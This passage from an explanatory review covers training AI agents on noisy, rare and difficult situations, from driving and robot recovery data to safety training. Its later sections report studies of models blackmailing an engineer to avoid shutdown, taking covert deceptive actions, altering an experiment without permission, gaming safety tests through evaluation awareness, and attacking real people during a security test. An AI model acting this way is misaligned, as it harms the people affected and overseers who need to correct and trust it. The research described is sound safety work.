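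Another option is to change the goal that a failed attempt is supposed to demonstrate. If the shop's agent refunds order B when the customer meant order A, the recording fails as an example of refunding A but may be a good example of refunding B. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) used language models to find these alternative goals. About 5.9% of the new labels were wrong, and extra checks reduced this to 2.9%. Relabeling saves data that a success filter would discard, but it presents the attempt as a success, so it doesn't teach the agent to notice that it has the wrong order.

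### The indoor training effect

Some evidence also suggests that clean training can prepare an agent better for a noisy world than noisy training does. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) compared two agents on simple versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. One trained in the ordinary game and the other in a noisy version, and both then played the noisy version. The agent with clean training often scored higher, even though the other had trained in the version used for the test.

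The researchers added the noise to the transition function *T*, which gives the probability of each next situation after an action. They drew random numbers δ from a bell curve centred on zero and used

*T*′ = *T* + δ,

rescaled so that the probabilities for each action still added up to 1. In Pac-Man, this meant that a ghost could occasionally jump to a square it could not normally reach. Across the three games, the researchers built 60 variants with different layouts, levels of noise and behaviour by the ghosts or the opposing paddle. In each comparison they averaged 500 agents, each of which had trained for 1,000 games.

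The effect did not depend on the artificial jumps. In some Pac-Man layouts, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against the teleporting ones.

To find out when clean training works better, Bono and colleagues listed every combination of situation and action that the agents tried, and measured the share that only one of the two agents had tried. The agent with clean training tended to do as well or better when this share was small, while the agent with noisy training tended to do better when it was large.

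MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* suggests that the rules of a game may be easier to learn without noise. Bono compares this to learning tennis indoors, where a player can master the strokes without wind. But a player who has practised only forehands indoors will struggle if the outdoor game also requires backhands.

Limited practice is probably part of the explanation. In theory, Q-learning, one of the study's two learning methods, finds the best policy for a fixed world if it tries every action in every situation often enough, so no agent trained elsewhere could beat it. But after only 1,000 games, an agent in a noisy world may not yet have learned to distinguish bad luck from bad moves.

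For the shop, clean training may be enough if the database is sometimes slow but always returns the right record, because the agent needs the same actions either way. It is less likely to be enough if a lookup can time out, because the agent then has to retry or use another tool, which it never needs to do in clean training. The games are also far simpler than the shop, and most of the agents learned by filling in a table of values rather than with a neural network. These comparisons also don't include a mixture of clean and noisy games, although mixing worked best for NoisyAgent.

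### Harmless mess and wrong answers

Messy inputs are less risky when the recorded response is correct. If a customer's message is full of spelling mistakes or a database returns half a record, the recording is still a good example as long as the clerk handles it properly. But if a clerk refunds a customer who isn't entitled to the money, the recording trains the agent to take the wrong action, even if the inputs are clean.

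Wrong answers do the most damage in rare situations because there are few correct examples to outweigh them. Suppose that 20 of the shop's 10,000 recordings show refund requests made after the deadline, and clerks wrongly approved eight of them. An agent that copies the clerks' proportions will approve 40% of such requests. But the eight bad recordings are 0.08% of the data, so a random check of 500 recordings would miss all eight about two times in three.

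Large models can tolerate a lot of messy data in their initial training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of unfiltered web text and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. With enough passes through the data, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted other text better after training on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. Adding documents with their words in random order often improved the results further. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without them.

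Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to be different, because a model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France should learn that it is. They did not train a model on such text. In a small check of web pages on four subjects, they found at least ten times as many pages supporting the correct answers to exam questions as contradicting them.

Filtering still makes sense when computing power is limited. The researchers estimate that training on an entire unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens (word fragments) would be worthwhile only at about 10³⁰ operations, or 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion selected tokens did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on the same number of random ones. Both studies measured general language ability, so they provide little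 evidence about how an agent handles a broken tool.

Ye and colleagues' maths experiments give a more direct example of harm from wrong labels. As an easily made substitute for real mistakes, they took a later step from the same solution, inserted it too early and marked it as wrong. Some of these steps were actually valid where they were inserted, so this trained the model to retract correct work. Average accuracy was 91.8% with clean data and rose to 95.5% with a 10% chance of a fake mistake before each step. At 50%, it fell to 74.6%, whereas real mistakes at the same rate had given the best results.

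Mistakes can also do harm after training if they remain in the agent's transcript. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) inserted failed actions and their error messages into agents' transcripts, which lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length. Removing existing errors made agents more likely to finish. The paper therefore rewards agents for making fewer failed actions as well as for completing the task. In all six test settings, agents trained this way made proportionally fewer errors than agents rewarded only for the outcome.

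## Adding rare events to driving and robot training

Companies record thousands of hours of driving a day, nearly all of it uneventful, while the events that matter most for safety hardly ever occur. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a truck carrying large trees, whose branches hid almost all of the vehicle from behind, appeared in fewer than five clips in hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings from the delivery company Meituan. Waiting for more such clips would take years, and staging dangerous events on real roads is expensive and risky. Traffic recordings also provide labels without manual annotation, because they show what each road user did next. For these reasons, driving is the most developed case of training on curated rare events.

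### Finding the rare scenes

One way to search old recordings is by rarity. Xia and colleagues, who built the navigation model for pavements described earlier, break each episode into features, such as a scooter close by on the left while the walker turns right. A feature that appears in *n* of *N* episodes scores

log[(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1)].

A feature found in half of the 287,820 episodes scores 0.7, and one found in only 28 scores 9.2. An episode's rarity is the sum of its feature scores divided by the square root of the number of features, which limits the advantage crowded scenes get from having more features.

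Developers can also look for planner error, meaning scenes where a model's path ends far from what actually happened, or for low time to collision. Rao and colleagues measure collision risk as the inverse of time to collision, so that higher values mean more danger. If **d** is the position of another road user relative to the target vehicle and **v** is its relative velocity,

risk = max(0, −**d** · **v**) / |**d**|².

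For a car 20 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 10 metres per second, the risk is 200 / 400 = 0.5, which corresponds to a collision in two seconds. Another score measures how erratically a vehicle moves, based on sudden changes in its acceleration and how fast it turns.

These criteria select mostly different scenes. Rao and colleagues took the 5% of scenes with the highest prediction error and the 5% with the highest collision risk, and only 1.4% of the scenes in either group were in both. If each group had 100 scenes, they would share about three, whereas chance would give about five. The scenes that were hardest to predict were no more likely than others to have a high collision risk. The group selected for erratic movement overlapped with each of the other two about twice as much as chance would predict, but still shared only nine to eleven scenes in 100.

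A developer who collects only the scenes where the planner fails will therefore miss most near-collisions. Time to collision, however, gives no special weight to unusual scenes such as a police officer waving traffic into the wrong lane, which a driving model may never have seen.

### What rare scenes add to a driving policy

Many recordings of rare events come from a single dashboard camera, but driving models usually expect several views. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the car's movement from the real front video of the event and uses a video generator to create the missing views.

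They fine-tuned NVIDIA's driving model, Alpamayo-R1, on 10,000 randomly chosen clips, either alone or with added rare scenes from NVIDIA and Waymo. They tested each version in closed loop, where the model's actions change what it sees next. The simulator rebuilds a recorded street in 3D and renders new camera images from wherever the model has driven the car, so small steering errors can build up. In the table, a higher score means better driving.

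| Fine-tuning data | Score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| Random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random clips and real rare scenes (NVIDIA) | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random clips and synthesised rare scenes (NVIDIA) | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random clips and real rare scenes (NVIDIA and Waymo) | 0.736 | 5.6% |
| Random clips and synthesised rare scenes (NVIDIA and Waymo) | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The random clips made by far the largest difference, raising the score by 18 points on a 100-point scale. That was about four fifths of the total gain from random clips and real rare scenes together. The random clips also produced most of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise for synthesised scenes. Adding NVIDIA's rare scenes raised the score by another 4.8 points when all the views were real and 3.2 when some were synthetic. Scores with real and synthesised scenes differed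 by less than two points, whether or not the training included Waymo's scenes.

The collision rates come from very few runs. Liu and colleagues describe 53 test events with two attempts at each, but the published rates and averages are consistent with only 18 results per policy, or 17 for the model without fine-tuning. Eight of the 18 are at complex intersections, six involve uncommon vehicles, two involve cyclists and two are in work zones. These totals imply that the model without fine-tuning collided ten times, the one trained on random clips collided twice, and those trained with NVIDIA's rare scenes never collided. The fall from ten collisions to two is too large to be due to chance, but the fall from two to none could easily be. A policy with a true collision rate of 15% would complete 18 runs without a collision about one time in 20.

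The study also added the rare scenes to the 10,000 random clips without training a comparison version on the same number of extra random clips. Part of the gain of three to five points may therefore come from having more data.

Adding Waymo's rare scenes to NVIDIA's lowered the score at complex intersections by about five points, with both real and synthesised views. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch. In the NVIDIA scenes, cones or closures overrode the lane markings in 671 cases and a person directed traffic in 62. The Waymo scenes had 52 cases of the first kind and none of the second. The test intersections included such situations, so rare scenes with ordinary intersections may have diluted the useful examples. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. For uncommon vehicles, adding Waymo's scenes raised the score by about five points with synthesised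 views and lowered it by two with real ones, which suggests that changes of this size are partly noise.

### Better on rare scenes, worse on ordinary ones

Rao and colleagues show more clearly how much training on rare events harms performance in ordinary driving. Their method, SAIL, predicts where road users will go. In training, it alters recorded paths according to what makes them difficult, for example by hiding some points or shifting the whole path. It also learns to group similar rare movements together. The table gives the average error, in metres, in predicting where pedestrians will be after 4.8 seconds. The first three rows use the same underlying predictor.

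| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 5% | Remaining 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.54 | 1.50 | 0.26 |
| Rare examples shown more often | 2.17 | 1.52 | 0.41 |
| Rare examples given more weight | 2.47 | 1.40 | 0.26 |
| SAIL | 1.69 | 1.17 | 0.25 |

Showing rare examples more often reduced the error on the hardest 1% by 15%, but it did not reduce it on the hardest 5% as a whole, and it raised the error on the other 95% by more than half. Giving rare examples more weight did no visible harm but helped only a little. SAIL did better on the hard cases and kept the final error on ordinary ones about the same, although its average error along the whole path on ordinary cases was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.14 for ordinary training. SAIL's published overall final error of 0.27 metres looks slightly too low, since errors of 1.17 metres on 5% of cases and 0.25 on the rest average about 0.30.

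The large gains on hard cases also depend on how the researchers chose those cases. They ranked scenes by an older predictor's errors, which guarantees that the older predictor does poorly on the hardest ones. On vehicle data, SAIL's final error on the hardest 1% under this ranking was 28.8% lower than the best competing model's. When the researchers instead ranked scenes separately by each model's own errors, SAIL's advantage on the worst 1% was 8.4%, though this test used different competing models and predicted six seconds ahead instead of two.

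Another comparison suggests that much of the benefit is general. SAIL's final error six seconds ahead was 9% lower than a rival's on the 1% of scenes with the highest collision risk, and 8% lower on scenes outside the riskiest 5%. The result for dangerous scenes alone could mislead a developer into thinking that SAIL is especially good at handling danger.

Mixing in ordinary data is a simpler protection. Training on hard examples alone had raised the average path error of Xia and colleagues' navigation model from 0.094 to 0.121 metres across all test episodes. Adding random examples brought it back down to 0.093 and reduced the error on the hard episodes slightly further, to 0.217. The error at the end of the path remained slightly higher than before fine-tuning, at 0.079 metres compared with 0.074.

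### An even mix of rare and ordinary clips

Cheng and colleagues used a half-and-half mix to deal with the truck carrying trees. Their system is a world model, a generator that produces video from a car's cameras, together with laser scans, when given the road layout and a description of each object. It handled common vehicles well but could not reliably draw very rare ones. They proceeded in three steps:

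1. They fine-tuned the generator on a set in which half the clips showed the rare truck and half showed ordinary driving. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters for a few hundred steps.
2. They used it to generate 500 ten-second clips of such trucks in varied surroundings.
3. They added these to 50,000 real clips and trained a separate model to detect vehicles.

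The detector trained on real clips alone found 1.0% of the trucks in a test with 99 labelled examples, and the one also trained on synthetic clips found 69.7%. Average precision on the regular test set barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%. Adding 500 ordinary clips instead could hardly have produced such an improvement, so the lack of that control matters less here than in OpenLongTail. However, the company had fewer than five real clips of these trucks, so the 99 examples probably show the same few vehicles many times, perhaps including those used to tune the generator.

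The detector's steady precision is good evidence that a small amount of rare data need not harm ordinary performance, but synthetic clips made up only 1% of its training data. Cheng and colleagues used the even mix for the generator, not the detector, and their evidence that the generator kept its ordinary abilities is example videos rather than scores from before and after tuning. They did not compare the even mix with other proportions, and freezing the original parameters probably protected the generator too. Their results support mixing in ordinary clips, but not any particular share.

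### Corrections and recoveries for robots

Demonstrations for robots contain few recoveries too. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1% of the episodes in DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of those episodes. In the paper's remedy, as in DAgger, the robot's own attempts determine which situations the expert demonstrates. A person watches the robot and takes over when a failure seems close, first moving the robot back to a familiar position and then completing the current part of the task. The attempt ends there, and the researchers retrain the robot on all the data collected so far.

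Moving back undoes some progress, so a conventional expert demonstration would leave it out. Hu and colleagues argue that it is easier to learn than the task itself, because many starting positions are acceptable but only a few final positions are. It also gives the robot another chance. Suppose a robot succeeds at one part of a task with probability *p*, recovers from a failure with probability *q*, and can retry as often as it likes. Its eventual chance of success at that part is

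*p* / [1 − (1 − *p*)*q*].

With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.8, this is about 94%. A task with five such parts, like hanging a shirt on a hanger, would succeed about 72% of the time with retries and 24% without them.

On the real shirt-hanging task, Hu and colleagues' robot succeeded in 78.3% of 60 attempts after training on five hours of data. *ALOHA Unleashed*, an earlier project, reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations, but it used a different robot and model. A fairer comparison gave each method the same budget of human-collected data. On shirt hanging, RaC needed at most half as much data as complete demonstrations to reach similar performance. It also did better than having people correct the robot without first moving it back.

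The comparison is equal only in human effort. When the robot completed an attempt without help, RaC added the recording to its training data without counting it as human effort, so it may have trained on more data in total than the version with complete demonstrations. Hu and colleagues also found that success rates rose with the number of recoveries per successful attempt. That doesn't prove the recoveries caused the success, because robots from later rounds had more training of every kind.

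Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EgoRecovery*, separated recovery data from other data more carefully. They placed objects in positions that mimic a failed attempt, such as a badly stacked cube, and recorded either a human-controlled robot or a person's bare hands fixing the problem. They tested each version of the robot on four tabletop tasks, with 20 attempts per task from normal starting positions and 20 from failed ones. All versions trained on 50 successful robot demonstrations, and the table shows what data the researchers added to these.

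| Added data | Success from normal start | Success from failed start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot recoveries and 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot recoveries and 300 human recoveries | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data, with EgoRecovery's method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

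Without recovery data, the robot never succeeded from a failed start in 80 attempts, even with 300 extra human successes. With 50 robot recoveries, it succeeded from failed starts 52.5% of the time. The researchers did not test 50 extra robot successes, so some of the gain from normal starts may come from the additional robot data. More successes would have been much less likely to teach the robot to recover.

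The equal-data comparison for human recordings is less decisive. When the training data already included 50 robot recoveries, adding 300 human recoveries led to 71.2% success from failed starts, while adding 300 human successes led to 65.0%. Each rate comes from 80 attempts, so the gap could be due to chance.

EgoRecovery's own method takes only the size and timing of each correction from the human recordings, because a hand and a robot gripper move differently. It learns the direction and grip from robot data. It also learns to judge when the robot needs to recover. When Ge and colleagues left the recovery signal on all the time, success from normal starts fell from 80.0% to 70.0%. Recovery behaviour can therefore interfere with ordinary work if the robot can't tell when recovery is needed.

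People could record recoveries about ten times as fast with their hands as with the robot, so 300 human recoveries take about as long to collect as 30 robot ones. Training with 80 robot recoveries gave 60.0% success from failed starts. Replacing 30 of them with 300 human recoveries, using EgoRecovery's method, gave 85.0% for the same recording time. Replacing another 30 with 300 more human recoveries lowered success to 75.0%, so human recordings could replace only some of the robot data.

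Hu and colleagues warn that staged failures may not match the mistakes a robot actually makes. The concern is reasonable for EgoRecovery's tests from failed starts, because the researchers staged those failures in much the same way as the ones used in training. The results from normal starts are more reassuring, since any mistakes there were the robot's own. Success in those tests also rose when the researchers added robot recoveries to the training data, although the same data included practice at finishing the task after each recovery.

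### Hazards missing from the simulator

Generated data can leave out the cause of a real failure. OpenLongTail builds its side views from a front camera, so it has no information about a cyclist approaching from a side street unless the front camera recorded them. It may show an empty road there instead. The clip would then show the recorded driver braking for no visible reason, or teach a policy that the side street was safe. The problem resembles the one in CoinRun, where adding levels did not help as long as the coin never moved.

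The test simulator also has limits, because it reconstructs real streets from recordings and moves the car with a simplified model of how vehicles respond. If that model treats a wet road like a dry one, a policy that brakes too late in the rain will still stop in time in the simulator. If other road users only follow their recorded paths, the test can't show how a pedestrian would react to a car that behaves unexpectedly. The detector test by Cheng and colleagues involves no driving, and they leave closed-loop tests with driving policies to future work.

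A developer would need nearly 400 independent runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 11.1% to 5.6%. Testing a policy 50 times at each of eight intersections would produce 400 runs, but they would mostly measure how it handles those eight intersections.

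## Training on difficult situations for safe behaviour

A car that brakes too late has usually failed to see or predict something, but an agent can also do harm when it fully understands the situation. Suppose the shop's agent refunds the wrong order, and the manager later asks whether anything went wrong. The agent could keep its record clean by hiding the mistake. Ordinary training conversations contain few conflicts like this, so developers write them and hope that what the agent learns carries over to conflicts nobody wrote.

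### An early attempt with a story filter

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a filter rather than an agent in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier had to reject any addition in which a character was injured. The researchers wanted a method for systems in which even one failure is too many, so they treated each injury the classifier missed as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

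The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples. Contractors then looked for injuries it missed, and the researchers added the results to the training data in three rounds: 1,492 examples written by hand, 12,514 automatic paraphrases, and 4,904 examples written with the help of a software tool. Each added example replaced an ordinary one, so the amount of data stayed the same.

After the three rounds, contractors took about twice as long to find a new failure, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. Performance hardly changed on 100,033 ordinary examples, and the first and last classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 that contained injuries. With so few misses, the test couldn't have detected even a halving of the failure rate. Much of the reliability came from a very strict threshold, which also made each classifier reject about a quarter of the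 harmless examples.

The team later judged that its first public announcement had been too positive. One researcher needed only about 40 minutes to find a graphic injury that the classifier accepted. With an ordinary 50% threshold, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the held-out examples from the final round as harmless, though most contained injuries, so it had learned little from that round's data. The researchers suspected that it had mainly learned to give higher risk scores to text in the contractors' style. They thought more frequent retraining might have helped, which fits Wallace and colleagues' finding that adversarial data helped only after many rounds. They also thought poor choices in the project could explain the weak results, so the results don't show that the approach can't work.

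### Reasoning from written principles

The story filter often failed because it didn't understand the text. If an agent does understand, the developer has to teach it which consideration should take priority. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The two teams trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short list of principles and reason about them before acting.

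The principles forbid covert actions, which the teams define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The principles also require the model to report violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and refuse and alert someone if it can't comply.

The tests comprised 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built them independently of the training environments, using different methods and for different purposes, so the tests were more strictly separated from training than in most of the agent studies described earlier. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A few failures remained, some serious.

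The improvement was much smaller in conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, where the rate of deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. A typical deception in these conversations is claiming to have fixed a user's code without having done so. OpenAI warns that the two kinds of test measure deception differently, and it doesn't fully know why the reduction was smaller. A shop would probably learn more from this second result, because its agent is more likely to exaggerate what it has done for a customer than to face an elaborate conflict of loyalties.

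These rates can't show whether the principles mattered or practice on difficult situations would have been enough. Testing this requires training on similar situations with and without an explanation of the right choice.

### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Anthropic ran such a comparison after its Claude 4 models did badly in staged dilemmas. In 2025, the company had reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behaviour largely to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In the dilemmas, the model was an agent that could act on its own.

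The researchers generated thousands of situations structured like the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the unethical option. They also tried a dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across three staged tests, which involved blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime.

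| Added training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasons in the responses | 3% |
| The same with reasons, more data (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests removed only a third of the misbehaviour. Adding the reasons for the good behaviour to the examples removed most of it. Results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

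The advice data worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples while using about 1/28 as much text. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Simple training on test-like situations did not reduce misbehaviour on broader measures. This makes it risky as well as inefficient, because a developer may get a reassuring score on a test that no longer predicts misbehaviour in other situations.

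Breadth alone helped little, however. In the last step of preparing the advice data, a model rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%, close to the rate with no added training. On the staged tests, the quality of the explanations therefore mattered more than how closely the training situations resembled the tests.

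Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like situations and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the test-like situations. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

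Small changes to ordinary safety chats also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed, but left the users' requests unchanged. Performance on the staged tests then improved somewhat faster during training. They call the improvement substantial in their introduction but small in their detailed results. The effect resembles the modest benefit Liu and colleagues got from adding irrelevant text to household and shop tasks.

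Even a model with a perfect score on these tests may fail in conflicts they don't cover. Claude Opus 4.5 had a perfect score of 0% on the staged dilemmas, but in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used new scenarios to find further failures in models from several companies. In one scenario, several models, including Opus 4.5, sometimes blocked or altered an experiment they objected to. They did this without permission, though they told the team. The researchers were searching for failures, so their results are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is.

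### Explaining the principle before giving examples

Examples of good behaviour can fit more than one principle, just as a mouse's route can fit both a real goal and a proxy goal. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small language model on identical chats that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things.

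The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions on political questions. The examples were the same, so the earlier documents must have determined how each copy generalised. A developer can therefore use such documents to specify in advance which principle the examples illustrate, instead of finding situations in which two principles disagree.

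The same method worked on a more serious problem. In the tests, a model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and has an opportunity to do harm to prevent this. The training examples were single chat exchanges without tools. The table shows the percentage of the time that two models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 54 |
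| Examples with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Explanatory documents, then examples | 5 | 7 |

The documents added 41 million tokens to the examples, so the last two rows don't compare equal amounts of training. For one model, more examples eventually closed the gap. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehaviour whether or not it was first trained on the documents. Explanations may therefore reduce the number of examples needed rather than teach something that examples can't. With the documents, the models needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as many examples to reach similar results.

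The documents also directly covered the subject of the test. For example, they explained how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The model had to apply this to an unfamiliar kind of task, but it didn't have to infer the principle from guidance on another subject.

Li and colleagues then compared explanations with more detailed rules. They wrote three guides around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one, about as long as the second, split them into many specific sub-rules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but reasons were better at preventing the model from twisting a rule to justify harm. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* describes a case in which a model treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule is supposed to prevent. Qwen2.5-32B misused rules this way 20% of the time with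 rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons.

In the shop, the equivalent would be to explain to the agent why it should report its own mistakes, for example because the manager can't correct an error they don't know about. An agent given only the rule "report wrong refunds" would have to guess whether to report a wrong address too.

Kutasov and colleagues got a similar benefit from more general material. They trained an experimental model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't written around blackmail and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. The researchers believe it mattered that many of the stories modelled good mental health, such as setting healthy boundaries and managing self-criticism, but they aren't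 certain and say any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

Later training could undo these effects. The Decoder notes that Li and colleagues hadn't tested their method against reinforcement learning and had studied only one form of misbehaviour. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiments don't show what happens when an agent is rewarded more for cutting corners. The shop could accidentally create such a reward if it scored its agent higher for reporting fewer mistakes.

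### When a dilemma looks like a test

Staged dilemmas often look artificial because a motive, an opportunity and compromising information all appear within a few emails, which rarely happens at work. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story. A model trained on such scenarios could learn to behave well only when a scenario looks like a test. That would be a proxy goal, and only a scenario that the model believes is real could distinguish it from the intended goal.

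The same problem affects the measurements. Let *a* be the share of test episodes that the model takes for tests, *t* its rate of misbehaviour in those episodes, and *u* its rate in the rest. Then

measured rate = *a* · *t* + (1 − *a*) · *u*.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the episodes it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If training raises the share it recognises to 90%, the measured rate falls to 1%, although the model's behaviour in real use would not change.

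OpenAI and Apollo Research found signs of this effect. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. Their training against covert actions also made the models more aware of tests, as did ordinary reinforcement learning to improve capabilities.

Awareness is unlikely to explain their whole result. For o3's measured rate to fall from 13% to 0.4% with *u* unchanged, o3 would have had to recognise at least about 97% of the episodes as tests, even if it never misbehaved in those. Awareness could still account for part of the fall, and it may be one reason the improvement was smaller in realistic conversations.

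By late 2026, recognition on that scale had begun to seem plausible. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

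A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and it may behave well either way. But if its good behaviour depended entirely on suspecting a test, and it did so in 96% of test episodes, it would misbehave 25 times as often in real use as in testing. A measured rate of 0.4% would then correspond to a real rate of 10%. Looking only at the episodes where the model expressed no suspicion doesn't help much. There would be about 40 of these in 1,000 episodes, and a model with a true rate of 7% would get through all 40 without misbehaving about one time in 20. The model might also suspect a test without writing this down.

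How strongly evaluation awareness changes behaviour therefore matters more than how often it occurs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether this awareness made its models' choices better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

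A small experiment on related models suggests that the effect can be large and can appear from one model version to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they could complete by cheating, with or without an opening line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment, but the two conditions differed by only one sentence, so the comparison isolates the effect of that cue.

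Models can also behave worse when they think they are in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take misbehaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

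Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests after the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better safety training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

A developer can reduce the uncertainty by building conflicts from ordinary work and changing one cue at a time. The shop could take a real conversation in which its agent refunded the wrong order, add the manager's question about mistakes, and test the agent both with the shop's usual instructions alone and with an extra line announcing an honesty test. If the agent admits the mistake 95% of the time with the line and 70% without it, the 70% rate is the better guide to its behaviour at work.

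## What deployed systems show

Companies rarely publish how their deployed AI agents fail or what they change afterwards. Driverless cars in the United States are a partial exception, because companies file reports on safety defects with the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One of the fullest records covers how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses, a rare situation that the company tried to make them handle better with new software.

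### A software fix for school buses

American drivers generally have to stop and wait when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus doing this, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

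Waymo had noticed a rise in such incidents too. Its engineers found a cause in October, and the company installed new software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo linked the fault to no collisions and to 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November.

In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates weren't working, but the rollout lasted until 17 November,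 so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

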